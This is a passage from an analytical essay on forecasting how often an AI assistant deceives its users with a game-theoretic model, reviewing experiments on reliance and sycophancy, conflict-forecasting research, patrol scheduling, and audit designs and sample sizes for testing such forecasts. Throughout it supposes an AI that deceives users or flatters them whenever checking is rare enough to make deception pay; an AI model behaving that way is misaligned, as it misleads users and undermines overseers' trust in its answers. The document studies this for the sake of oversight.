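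Experiments can raise the financial stakes while keeping the AI the same. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

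| Participants who could ask the AI | No money at stake | 10 cents at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which they asked, out of six | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| Correct answers | 11% | 16% |
| Declined to answer | 2% | 8% |

Because participants were randomly assigned to play for money or not, the difference supports the comparative prediction that people rely on AI less when mistakes cost more. The effect was modest, perhaps because the stakes were small.

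In another of the five experiments, with the same stakes, participants who could ask the AI declined only 2% of questions and got 17% right. They lost about 6 cents per question on average, when declining would have cost them nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues also asked how confident participants were, and the average was about 74 out of 100. If we treat that as a 74% chance of being right, they could expect to gain almost 5 cents per question by answering, so their choices made sense given the payoffs and a badly mistaken belief. A modeller who assumed that they knew their chances could easily misread these choices and conclude that they hated to admit ignorance, or hardly cared about 10 cents.

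Shaw and Nave (2026) found a larger effect in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, but their experiment changed values and beliefs together. Participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and could consult an AI that the researchers had set to get some of them wrong. In the first experiment, people who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. In a later experiment with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the AI's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else. The money made mistakes more costly and the feedback showed people that the AI was unreliable, so the experiment can't show how much of the 22-point difference came from each.

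The way an AI presents its answers can also affect how users check them, even when checking takes the same effort and an error would do the same harm. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people's checking depended on how a language model displayed its uncertainty, and that one display led them to report relying on the AI more than they did with no display.

### Advice that users like

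Users may enjoy some misleading answers, although the payoff of −4 for acting on a deceptive answer treats being misled as simply bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read an AI's verdict on a hypothetical dispute, and in the other they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The AI either approved of the user's behaviour or criticised it. In both experiments, participants rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the approving AI, and they trusted it 6% to 9% more. It also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

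If the user in the small game got a payoff of 2 from enjoying approval, and checking spoiled that enjoyment, acting on a deceptive answer would be worth −2 instead of −4. Checking would then prevent a loss of only 2, and the predicted rate of deception would rise from 25% to 50%. If approval were worth 3 or more, checking would never be better than complying, and the AI would always deceive.

The experiments don't show that approval is worth that much. The 13% is an increase in an average rating, about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in the live experiment, and doesn't measure how many people came back. The researchers had also told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so participants may have been avoiding condemnation more than seeking flattery. They may also have wanted to return because they thought the approving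 AI was more reliable. Some called it "objective" and "fair", and participants learned only afterwards that its stance was part of the experiment. Even a person who hates being misled would go back to an AI they wrongly thought was honest.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no demand for more flattery than ordinary assistants already provide. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more flattering. Of the ordinary chatbot's arguments, 62% favoured the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the flattering one. About 65% of participants asked for the same chatbot again, and the share was 1.5 percentage points lower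 for the flattering one. This difference is small and barely distinguishable from chance, though the request is better evidence than a stated intention because it had real consequences for a randomly chosen 1% of people. The two studies are compatible if people dislike condemnation but don't want unlimited praise, or if they want approval for personal conflicts but not for investments.

Conlon and Schwardmann also measured participants' decisions. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it favoured each side's leaning, while the more flattering one had no clear effect. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and correct for it. In their model, the AI shifts its honest advice towards the user's leaning, and the user subtracts the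 average shift before giving the remaining advice some weight. They assume that users know how sycophantic AI is on average and want only an accurate answer.

Users' decisions don't show how much they discounted the advice for flattery. In this model, the results for both chatbots fit users who subtract all the flattery they expect from an ordinary chatbot and give the remaining advice 21% of the weight in their decision. The results fit equally well if users subtract nothing and give the advice 30% of the weight, provided the ordinary chatbot shifts its advice by about 0.15 standard deviations and the flattering one by about 0.46. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the ordinary chatbot brought weekly AI users closer together than it brought other people, which could mean that weekly users had learned from experience to discount flattery. But weekly users also found the conversations more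 useful, so they may just have given the advice more weight.

### Estimating both payoffs in one setting

Yazan and colleagues' experiment comes closest to providing both of the user's payoffs, because participants received £12.50 an hour and lost a 10 pence bonus for each wrong answer. At that rate, 10 pence is the pay for 29 seconds. The whole session took about 20 minutes on average, including a tutorial and questionnaires, so participants can't have averaged much more than three minutes per question. If a check took between 15 seconds and three minutes, that time was worth between 5 and 63 pence, or between half and six times the bonus it could save.

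Those prices can't be the participants' real payoffs. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so even a perfect check saved only 5 pence on average. At those prices almost nobody should have checked, but 82 people checked every answer. They may have been curious, enjoyed being right, wanted to do what the researchers seemed to expect, or valued their time at less than £12.50 an hour.

Inferring the payoffs from behaviour doesn't narrow the range either. Suppose every participant knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time and that a check always worked. The 82 who checked everything must then have found checking less than half as bad as the harm from following a wrong answer. The 63 who never opened an outside source must have found it more than half as bad, unless they checked in some other way. Across the two groups, any ratio of the burden of checking to the harm is possible, and even these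 limits depend on a belief that participants may not have held.

Evidence about how much harm mistakes cause outside experiments is weaker still. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it, and more than half reported making mistakes at work by relying on it too much. Those figures don't show how much harm the mistakes caused. Research on human review has a similar gap. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems with almost equal accuracy that needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability, but those percentages don't show how much time or money each review took.

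The evidence therefore doesn't support a numerical range for either payoff, even in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. When the harm is 4, it gives no reason to set the loss from checking at 1 rather than 3, although the predicted rate of deception is 25% of answers with a loss of 1 and 75% with a loss of 3.

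## How forecasts from judged payoffs have done in other fields

Forecasters in politics and security rarely have measured payoffs either. They rely on judgements about what each party wants, and some have published enough results to show how well this works.

### Game theorists against role-players

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) tested whether game theorists can forecast real disputes. The six disputes included a nurses' strike, a pay dispute between American football players and team owners, and a protest by Dutch artists against their government. Participants read a description of a dispute and picked the most likely outcome from a list. Some, mostly students, used only their own judgement. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, of whom 21 sent forecasts. A third group, again mostly students, acted out the dispute as the people involved, and Green counted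 the decision they reached as their forecast.

The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37%, and the people using unaided judgement 28%. Random guesses would have been right 27% of the time.

*Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002), a reply in the same journal, points out that the game theorists owed their lead over unaided judgement to a single case. A drug company's board had to decide what to do about a drug when the company's interests conflicted with those of its customers, who weren't represented. The game theorists got this case right 84% of the time, but averaged 28% in the other five, no better than chance. Armstrong wasn't a neutral judge, since his earlier experiments had supplied four of the six disputes and many of the role-play results, but the arithmetic is correct.

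Other replies suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. Green responded in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005) by adding three disputes of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast. Green also dropped the drug company case because it involved no interaction between opposing parties.

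| Dispute | Random guess | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment in steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
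| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight disputes, which would happen about once in 256 times if the two methods were equally good. More experienced game theorists were no more accurate than the others. Before hearing the results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts typically expected the game theorists to be right half the time.

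These studies tested the judgment of game theorists more than the accuracy of formal game models. Green didn't ask anyone to write down payoffs or solve for an equilibrium, and he acknowledges having no evidence that the game theorists built formal models. In the 2002 study, the game theorists spent about 40 minutes on each forecast. Five economics students rated how far the game theorists had applied game theory, based on their explanations, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Ten other game theorists had declined to take part because they thought game theory was unsuitable for these disputes or the descriptions lacked information they needed. A carefully built model might therefore have done better, but these results are not evidence that it would have.

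Game theory may still be useful for setting up a forecast, despite the role-players' success. According to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a student's summary of a reply by George Wright, the economist Gary Bolton objected that designing a role-play requires game theory. Someone has to decide who the parties are and what each can do. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green told critics that role-playing was still the better forecasting method and invited supporters of game theory to repeat the study.

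Comparing a dispute with similar past ones also helped. Green (2003), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that experts who did this in a structured way were right 45% of the time, compared with about a third for experts using unaided judgement. This gives some support to Gilboa and colleagues' view of models as cases to compare with real situations, although Green's experts compared real conflicts with each other rather than with models.

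### Expert scores and the models built on them

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has built models that forecast the outcome of negotiations. Experts on a dispute score each party's position, its influence, and how much it cares about the issue. The model derives payoffs from the positions, so the modeller doesn't assign them separately. The further an outcome is from a party's position, the lower that party's payoff.

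One of Bueno de Mesquita's published examples is a European negotiation over how many years to allow before emission standards applied to medium-sized cars. Scholz, Calbert and Smith reproduce the scores and reconstruct the older version of the model in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (2011). Each country's weight is its influence multiplied by its concern. Germany has an influence of 0.16 and a concern of 80, so its weight is 12.8.

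| Preferred delay | Countries | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Denmark, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands | 24.8 |
| 7 years | Belgium, Greece, Ireland | 9.3 |
| 10 years | France, Italy, United Kingdom | 33.6 |

The model first computes which position would beat every other in a weighted vote. That position is seven years, because the countries that want seven or fewer have a combined weight of 34.1, slightly more than the 33.6 for those that want ten.

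The model then goes through each pair of countries. If Germany challenges France, the countries at four years support Germany, those at ten support France, and those at seven are indifferent. Germany's chance of winning is therefore 24.8/(24.8 + 33.6), or 42%. France might also give in without a fight. The model uses France's concern, 60 out of 100, as the probability that France resists, so Germany's chance of getting its way is 40% plus 42% of the remaining 60%, or about 65%. Each country challenges another if it expects a higher payoff from doing so than from leaving it alone. Some countries then change position, and the process repeats until the dispute is settled.

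Small errors in the experts' scores can matter. If the United Kingdom's concern were 95 instead of 90, the winning position in the weighted vote would jump from seven years to ten, while the weighted average of all the positions would rise only from 7.39 years to 7.42. The later rounds of challenges might reduce or increase the effect of that jump. Bueno de Mesquita often reruns a forecast with randomly varied scores and reports a range, which would show this kind of sensitivity.

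The best-known evidence for the older model comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. *The New Nostradamus* quotes him as saying that the agency tested the model on scores of issues before the outcomes were known and found it accurate 90% of the time. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, Bueno de Mesquita (2011) gives the same figure for more than 1,700 cases but acknowledges that it isn't clear what counted as accurate. Green had pointed out that the government analysts who supplied the scores were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green left out Feder's stricter measure, on which the model was exactly right in about 60% of cases and the analysts only half as often.

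By the stricter measure, the model improved on the analysts' own forecasts, but the improvement might have come from combining their scores systematically rather than from the game. Comparing the model with a simpler method could help separate the two explanations. For decisions in the European Union, the political scientist Christopher Achen averaged the parties' positions, weighted by influence and concern. Bueno de Mesquita reports that this average did at least as well as every more complex model in the comparison, including his own older one. In the car emissions example, Achen's method would forecast 7.4 years without modeling challenges, threats or an equilibrium.

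Bueno de Mesquita argues that the European Union was a hard test for his model, which is about coercion, because EU members cooperate and trade favours. He reports that a newer, more complex version beat its rivals in most tests on the same data, and did better on issues closer to the competitive politics it was built for. He calls these tests preliminary because one of the version's important inputs hardly varied in the data. Comparing the model with the weighted average on the CIA's cases would be more informative, since the 90% figure comes from those cases.

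The experts' part in the forecasts is also the hardest to examine. Scholz and colleagues complain that Bueno de Mesquita hasn't described in the open literature how he collects and interprets the experts' judgements. Someone who has the equations but lacks that skill might get worse results. In Publishers Weekly's *Politics Is Predictable* (2009), Bueno de Mesquita says the model doesn't apply to choices people make without needing to negotiate. A user deciding whether to check an answer is making that kind of choice.

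### Patrols that don't need an exact forecast

Security agencies have used judged payoffs to plan patrols. The payoffs go into a game in which a defender commits to a random schedule and an attacker watches the patrols before choosing a target. ARMOR, a system at Los Angeles International Airport, used this approach to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols. *PROTECT* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) describes a later system that the US Coast Guard began using in Boston harbour in April 2011.

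A simplified example shows why such a schedule can work despite errors about the attacker. Suppose the defender would lose 6 from an attack on an unguarded ferry terminal and 3 from an attack on an unguarded pier, and a patrol at either place would prevent the loss. With only one patrol, the defender can guard the terminal two thirds of the time and the pier one third. The average loss is then 2 wherever the attacker strikes, so the defender doesn't have to know which target the attacker prefers. If the terminal is really worth 9 to the defender, the same schedule risks an average loss of 3, compared with 2.25 for the best schedule and 4.5 for one that divides the patrol equally. A moderate error in the defender's own payoffs therefore makes the schedule worse but not useless.

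PROTECT's payoffs came from a firm of risk analysts, who scored targets in the harbour by factors such as economic damage and loss of life. The designers assumed that longer inspections were more likely to stop an attack. For example, if protecting a target was worth 150 and failing to protect it −50, an inspection with a 50% chance of stopping an attack was worth 50. In Boston, they also assumed that the attacker gained exactly what the defender lost.

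ARMOR had assumed that attackers always choose their best target. PROTECT allowed for mistakes by modeling the attacker's choice with the logit formula from quantal response equilibrium. After talking to Coast Guard experts, the designers put the attacker's sensitivity to payoffs, λ, between 0.5 and 4. They used 1.5, which gave the defender the best average result across that range. This gives up some protection against an attacker who always chooses the best target in return for better results against one who makes mistakes.

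The designers tested this choice in simulations. Over most of the plausible range of λ, the schedule did better than one designed for a perfect attacker, and it kept that advantage when they added random errors to the attacker's payoffs. These errors helped the defender, because an attacker with different priorities might pass over the target whose loss would hurt the defender most. However, the simulated attackers followed the logit formula, so the tests don't show how a real attacker would behave.

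The field evidence is mostly about the patrols. Before PROTECT, Coast Guard boats patrolled much more on some days of the week than on others, and they didn't consistently visit the most valuable targets more often. Afterwards, the weekly pattern disappeared and the valuable targets got steadier coverage. A Coast Guard team playing terrorists judged the patrols a better deterrent than before. Crews also reported more illegal activity, after a period with no documented reports.

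This is good evidence that the schedules became less predictable, but only weak evidence that they prevented attacks. Crews received better guidance along with the new schedules, and no comparison port kept the old ones. More reports of illegal activity could mean better observation, more crime or both. Four of the eight people who wrote the evaluation worked for the Coast Guard, and the rest were at the university that built the system. The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* reports that New York and Los Angeles adopted the system after Boston. This suggests that the Coast Guard found the schedules useful, but they could be useful even if the attacker's payoffs were wrong.

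### How an AI and its users compare

Green's game theorists had only a short description to work from, while the analysts who scored governments for Bueno de Mesquita's model knew the parties well. Nobody knows an AI's preferences that well. Developers know what they rewarded, but the trained model may not pursue it, and its stated preferences vary with context. Analysts can better judge what an AI company wants, because companies have customers, costs and a public record. Forecasts of how a company will design its AI therefore deserve more confidence than forecasts based on the AI's supposed preferences, but company decisions can still be hard to predict. Green's game theorists did best on the drug company's decision but worse than chance on the telephone company takeover and the investment in steel plants.

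Experts also need a chance to learn from their mistakes. The student's summary of Wright's reply describes a review of 20 studies of expert judgement. Experts did well in six, poorly in nine, and had mixed results in five. They did well at tasks such as forecasting the weather and predicting the number of tricks in a bridge game, and the reviewers concluded that performance depended partly on whether people could learn to judge the task well. AI companies could learn quickly about some behaviour because they can observe millions of conversations. They would learn much less about deception that neither users nor graders detect, and a new version of the model might behave differently.

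Achen's weighted average shows why a forecast should also be compared with a simple alternative. For an AI assistant, an obvious one is the previous version's deception rate. If that rate was 3%, a game that predicts 4% is useful only if its forecasts are usually closer to the true rate than the previous version's rate is. The models of AI honesty discussed in earlier sections don't include this comparison for deployed assistants.

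An AI company could still use judged payoffs to choose a policy that works across a range of them, as the Coast Guard did. Suppose the payoffs are those of the small game, and the company commits to checking a fixed share of its AI's answers. If undetected deception is worth 4 to the AI, honesty becomes its better choice when the company checks just over a third of answers. If undetected deception is worth 8, the company has to check just over 60%. A company that doesn't know which value is right can check the larger share, which lowers the average payoff from an honest answer only from about 3.67 to 3.4. If it checked the smaller share and undetected deception was worth 8, the AI would always deceive, and the average payoff would be about −3. The company still needs to know roughly how much the AI could gain from deception, but it doesn't need to predict how often the AI will deceive.

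AI developers also have an advantage over forecasters of strikes and wars. Armstrong and Green think the role-players were accurate because acting out a dispute is more realistic than analysing it. Green had to use students in place of government ministers and union leaders, but a developer can observe the actual AI interacting with real users.

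## The checks that would justify a prediction about a deployed system

A company that runs an AI assistant can audit the assistant's answers and see how users respond. A modeller with access to those records could test a forecast from the small game instead of only defending the game's payoffs. Suppose the forecast is that the assistant will deceive its users in 25% of answers. Six checks would show how far to trust that forecast. Their order matters because the modeller has to name the system before estimating its payoffs, and register the prediction before seeing the result.

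### Naming the system, its users and the process

The forecast has to cover a particular version of the assistant, particular users, the kinds of question they ask, and a set period. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their figures cover users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and exclude business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A rate for that group may not apply to a law firm that uses the same model to read contracts.

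The modeller also has to say what would bring the assistant and its users to equilibrium. *Testing game theory* (Weibull, 2000) describes two interpretations from John Nash's doctoral thesis. In one, rational players who know each other's preferences play once. In the other, which Nash called the mass-action interpretation, members of large populations are repeatedly matched at random and choose based on what they have seen of past play. The second fits an assistant better, since few users know what an AI prefers. For the AI's side, the modeller might propose that the company retrains the model every few months to strengthen whatever behaviour has produced high payoffs.

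Weibull also proposes an experiment to find out whether behaviour has settled. People play some learning rounds and then some recorded ones, and the researcher tests whether the mix of choices in the recorded rounds is stable. The researcher goes on to test for equilibrium only if it is. A company could do the same with weekly rates of deception and checking. The forecast fails this check if the modeller can't name a process that would make behaviour settle, or if the company replaces the model before the rates settle. Stable rates aren't enough to pass, because a model that nobody retrains may deceive at a steady rate whatever its users do.

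### Payoffs from independent assessors

If the payoffs describe the situation rather than the modeller's expectations, other informed people should assign similar ones. The modeller can ask several people who know the product to fill in the table separately, without seeing the forecast. They may use different scales, so the modeller should compare quantities that don't depend on scale, such as the ratio of *k*, the payoff lost by checking, to *L*, the harm that checking a deceptive answer prevents. If five assessors give ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9, the predicted deception rates range from 10% to 90%.

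Even agreement on the ranking of outcomes can be hard to get. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, collected short stories meant to have the structure of particular games. They found numerical payoffs hard to turn into stories, so they asked for rankings instead. They still rejected 34 of the 80 prisoner's dilemmas that paid writers produced, often because the story described a different game, such as chicken or a stag hunt.

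Chan and colleagues then had GPT-3 write 400 stories for each type of game, and three contractors answered a list of yes-or-no questions about the stories. The researchers answered the same questions for 20 stories of each type. They disagreed with the majority of contractors on at least one question in 85% of the prisoner's dilemmas, 28% of the games about sharing something, and 30% of the games about punishing someone who broke an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the contractors had most trouble judging whether the explanations of the players' incentives made sense. A later GPT-3 model did about as well as contractors in a test on 30 punishment stories.

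Many of the stories were incoherent and the contractors weren't specialists, so experts on an AI product might agree much more often. But the contractors still read the incentives differently from the researchers despite regular feedback on their mistakes. A forecast fails this check if the assessors' rankings describe different games, or if their numbers imply very different rates. Agreement doesn't prove the payoffs are right, since the assessors may all share a mistaken picture of AI.

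### Estimates in place of judgements

*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys a way of estimating payoffs by simulation. The researcher writes a simulation of the situation, picks a limited set of strategies, and runs every combination many times. Each player's average result goes into a payoff table. The researcher solves the table, looks for new strategies that would beat the solution, adds them, and repeats. Researchers have used the method to study auctions, financial markets and computer security.

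Because the averages are only estimates, the table may have equilibria that the real game lacks. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 auction games at random to illustrate this. With 100 simulations of each combination of strategies, many false equilibria appeared, and they gradually disappeared as the number rose to 1,000. The survey also gives a formula for how many simulations are enough. If single results vary over a range *c*, the table contains *n* payoffs, and the researcher accepts a probability δ (delta) that some estimate is off by more than ε (epsilon), each combination needs

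*c*² ln(2*n*/δ) / (2ε²)

simulations. In the small game, *n* is 8. If single results can fall anywhere from −4 to 4, keeping every estimate within 0.25 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 simulated conversations for each of the four pairs of choices. Errors of that size in the user's payoffs would still leave the predicted deception rate anywhere between 12.5% and 37.5%. Other formulas in the survey require fewer simulations when results vary little.

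Scoring the results would be harder than running the simulations. In an auction, a bidder's payoff is mostly profit, which a program can calculate. For an assistant, the program could record how long checking took and which mistakes users acted on, but someone would have to decide how much those mattered to the user. They would also need another way to estimate the AI's payoff for undetected deception, such as using the preferences the model expresses when choosing between outcomes.

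Inverse game theory starts with behaviour and looks for payoffs that would make it an equilibrium, whereas the usual analysis starts with payoffs and predicts behaviour (*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, 2026). Many payoffs usually fit the same behaviour. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) point out that a payoff table of zeros fits any behaviour, because no player can gain by switching. They therefore estimate the whole set of payoff tables that fit.

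The set of payoffs that fit the observed behaviour can change abruptly with a tiny change in that behaviour. If an AI never deceives, we can infer only that honesty is worth at least as much to it as deception. If it deceives once in a million answers and is exactly in equilibrium, the two must be worth the same. We can't distinguish these cases with any realistic sample, and Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the set reliably for every exact equilibrium. The set can be estimated if the players use every action they choose at least some minimum share of the time, or if the researcher allows them to be slightly out of equilibrium. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the players try so few of their options that the set of matching payoffs has no limits.

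Inferring payoffs by assuming equilibrium is also circular if the researcher then uses those payoffs to predict the same behaviour. A researcher who observes 25% deception can infer that *k*/*L* is 1/4, put 1/4 into the game and get 25% back. This match is not evidence that the players are in equilibrium. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains that payoffs are easier to recover if the researcher assumes that players make mistakes, as in quantal response equilibrium. But the estimates then depend on that assumption instead.

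A wrong assumption about how players choose can reverse a prediction. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2019) gives an example of two firms that each decide whether to enter a market. The firms might play a Nash equilibrium, or they might be cautious and both stay out whenever reasoning alone doesn't settle who will enter. With suitable payoffs for each, both accounts fit the same records exactly. If a government offers one firm a subsidy for serving markets that the other stays out of, the number of unserved markets falls if the firms play a Nash equilibrium but may rise if they are cautious, because each firm then fears in more markets that the other will enter.

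Kashaev and Salcedo prove that researchers can tell such accounts apart if they observe something that varies enough and affects one player's payoffs separately from the other's. A company could create some of that variation by making answers easier for some users to check than for others.

A researcher who can't find exact payoffs may still be able to find limits on them through partial identification. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes the procedure. The researcher first works out which values fit the data alone, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how much each one narrows the range, so readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the data. In games with several equilibria, the approach can also give limits on payoffs without assuming which equilibrium the players reach.

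Suppose a user doesn't check an assistant's answers when a researcher says that 20% are deceptive, but does check when told that the rate is 40%. If the user believes these figures, chooses the better option each time and can detect every deception by checking, *k*/*L* must be between 0.2 and 0.4. If other users are similar, the game predicts deception in 20% to 40% of answers. This isn't circular, because the researcher infers the range from the user's choices at announced rates rather than from the deception rate the game is supposed to predict.

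A claim can fail at this stage because the evidence contradicts an assigned payoff, or because the modeller has no evidence about a payoff the claim depends on. For an assistant, missing evidence is the more likely problem, especially for the AI's own payoffs.

### The payoffs for which the claim holds

The modeller should report every set of payoffs for which the claim is true, not just the set in the table. In the small game, this region depends heavily on the claim:

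| Claim | Condition on the user's payoffs |
|---|---|
| Some deception and some checking occur | *k* is above zero and below *L* |
| The AI deceives in 20% to 30% of answers | *k* is between 20% and 30% of *L* |
| Doubling *k* doubles deception | *k* is above zero and below half of *L* |

All three claims also require that the AI prefers undetected deception to honesty, and honesty to detected deception. If the evidence puts *k* between 20% and 40% of *L*, the claims about some deception and about doubling hold throughout that range. The claim of 20% to 30% holds for only half of it, so it fails this check. The modeller can weaken it or collect more evidence, but shouldn't add an assumption just to make it pass. Molinari quotes a similar warning from 1950, by the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl, against choosing a model in order to get a definite answer.

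The report should also say what happens if the players don't choose as the model assumes. Under the logit formula with λ at 1, raising *k* from 1 to 2 increases deception from 26% to 40%, which is in the claimed direction but less than the claimed doubling.

### A registered prediction and new data

Before anyone sees the results, the modeller should publish the forecast, the method of measurement and the result that would count as failure. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance. They also finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving users about tool use, before they looked at the measurements from GPT-5.4's release. They acknowledge that the forecasts included a change they made to their method after the release. Their method, which doesn't use payoffs, was to take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the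 next reply, and use another model to count the misbehaviour.

The test data also have to be new. If the modeller estimated *k*/*L* from conversations in March, they should test the forecast on conversations from a later month or from different users.

Auditors then need a way to tell deception from error. Comparing answers with the facts isn't enough, because an AI can make an honest mistake, or deceive with an answer that it had grounds to think false but that turns out to be true.

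Auditors could adapt the method that Ren and colleagues used to compare models' statements with their beliefs. They would ask the model the same question several times in a neutral setting, keeping any documents it relied on but removing whatever might have given it a reason to mislead. If the neutral answers agree with each other and contradict what the model told the user, the auditors record a deception. If the model makes the same false claim in both settings, they record an error. If the neutral answers disagree, the model has no stable belief to compare, and the auditors record the case as undecided. Asking the model to rate its own answer wouldn't be enough. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) collects such ratings and cautions that they don't directly establish what a model believes.

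Suppose auditors examine 800 answers and find 180 deceptions and 80 undecided cases. The deception rate in this sample is between 22.5% and 32.5%. If undecided cases are deceptive as often as the others, the rate is 25%, but the auditors should report the full range as well.

Honest mistakes also change the game's prediction, because a user who checks avoids the harm from mistakes as well as from deception. If both do the same harm, users are indifferent between complying and checking when 25% of answers are either mistaken or deceptive. If 10% of the AI's honest answers are mistaken, the predicted deception rate therefore falls from 25% to about 17%.

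### How many answers to audit

To measure a rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, auditors need about

1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

independent answers. For a rate of 25% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is about 800. Answers to the same user tend to be alike, so they count for less. If the auditors take ten answers from each user, and the correlation between answers to the same user is 0.1, they need about 1,500.

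A comparative prediction can take far fewer. Suppose the company makes checking twice as costly for one group of users, and the game predicts that deception will rise from 25% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the auditors need about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

answers in each condition, or 55 in this case. That would show that deception rose, but not that it doubled. With 55 answers per condition, an observed rise of 25 points would be consistent with a true rise of anything from about 8 to 42 points. Measuring the rise to within 5 points takes about 670 answers per condition.

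Auditing errors also distort comparisons less than they distort forecasts of a single rate. If auditors miss half of all deceptions, a true rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and a correct forecast of 25% appears wrong. But a rise from 25% to 50% looks like a rise from 12.5% to 25%, which is still a doubling. If the auditors also mistake 5% of honest answers for deceptive ones, they measure a rise from about 16% to 27.5%, which understates the ratio but has the right direction. The modeller also needs to know less about the payoffs, because the predicted doubling holds for any *k* below half of *L*.

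Many theories would predict more deception when checking is harder, so finding it wouldn't be strong evidence for this one. Raising the AI's penalty for getting caught would be a better test. The Nash equilibrium predicts no change in deception, while the logit version with λ at 1 predicts a fall from 26% to 13% when the penalty rises from 2 to 6. Auditors would need about 140 answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

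These numbers apply only if the AI has had time to adapt to how users behave. If both groups of users have the same model and nobody retrains it, there is no reason to expect it to deceive one group more than the other, unless it can tell them apart. The company would therefore have to train a separate version on each group's behaviour. Two versions may differ by chance, so a convincing test needs several training runs for each group, however many answers the auditors read from each run.

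Detecting a change in rare behaviour also takes much larger samples. If an assistant deceives in 35 of every 100,000 answers, detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 67,000 answers per condition.

### What a failed test shows

If the registered forecast was 25% and auditors find 3%, the forecast was wrong, but the theory of equilibrium may still hold. Weibull illustrates this with a version of the ultimatum game in which one player can split the money equally or propose to keep 90% of it, and the other can accept the unequal split or leave both with nothing. The standard prediction is that the first player proposes the unequal split and the second accepts, but many people offer an equal split.

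Weibull shows that this prediction depends on several assumptions. The second player has to prefer 10% to nothing and act on that preference. The first player has to know this, prefer 90% to 50%, and act accordingly. If the second player would rather reject an unfair offer, and the first player knows it, the equal split is the equilibrium. In that case, the experiment supports the theory and refutes only the assigned payoffs.

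A modeller who finds 3% deception can't just blame the payoffs, because any failed prediction could be explained that way. Weibull proposes measuring preferences first, by asking the players to rank the possible courses of play. He warns that people may misreport their rankings if they expect their opponents to see them. One of his suggestions is to have each person play against computer programs that act on the other players' stated preferences, so that nobody gains by misreporting. If the payoffs have passed independent tests and the forecast still fails, the assumption about how the players choose is more likely to be wrong.

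### Simple rivals

A forecast can pass all these tests and still be no more accurate than assuming that last month's deception rate will continue. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model. Their method did better on 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on average. They had registered the hypothesis that their method would do better, and the data did not support it.

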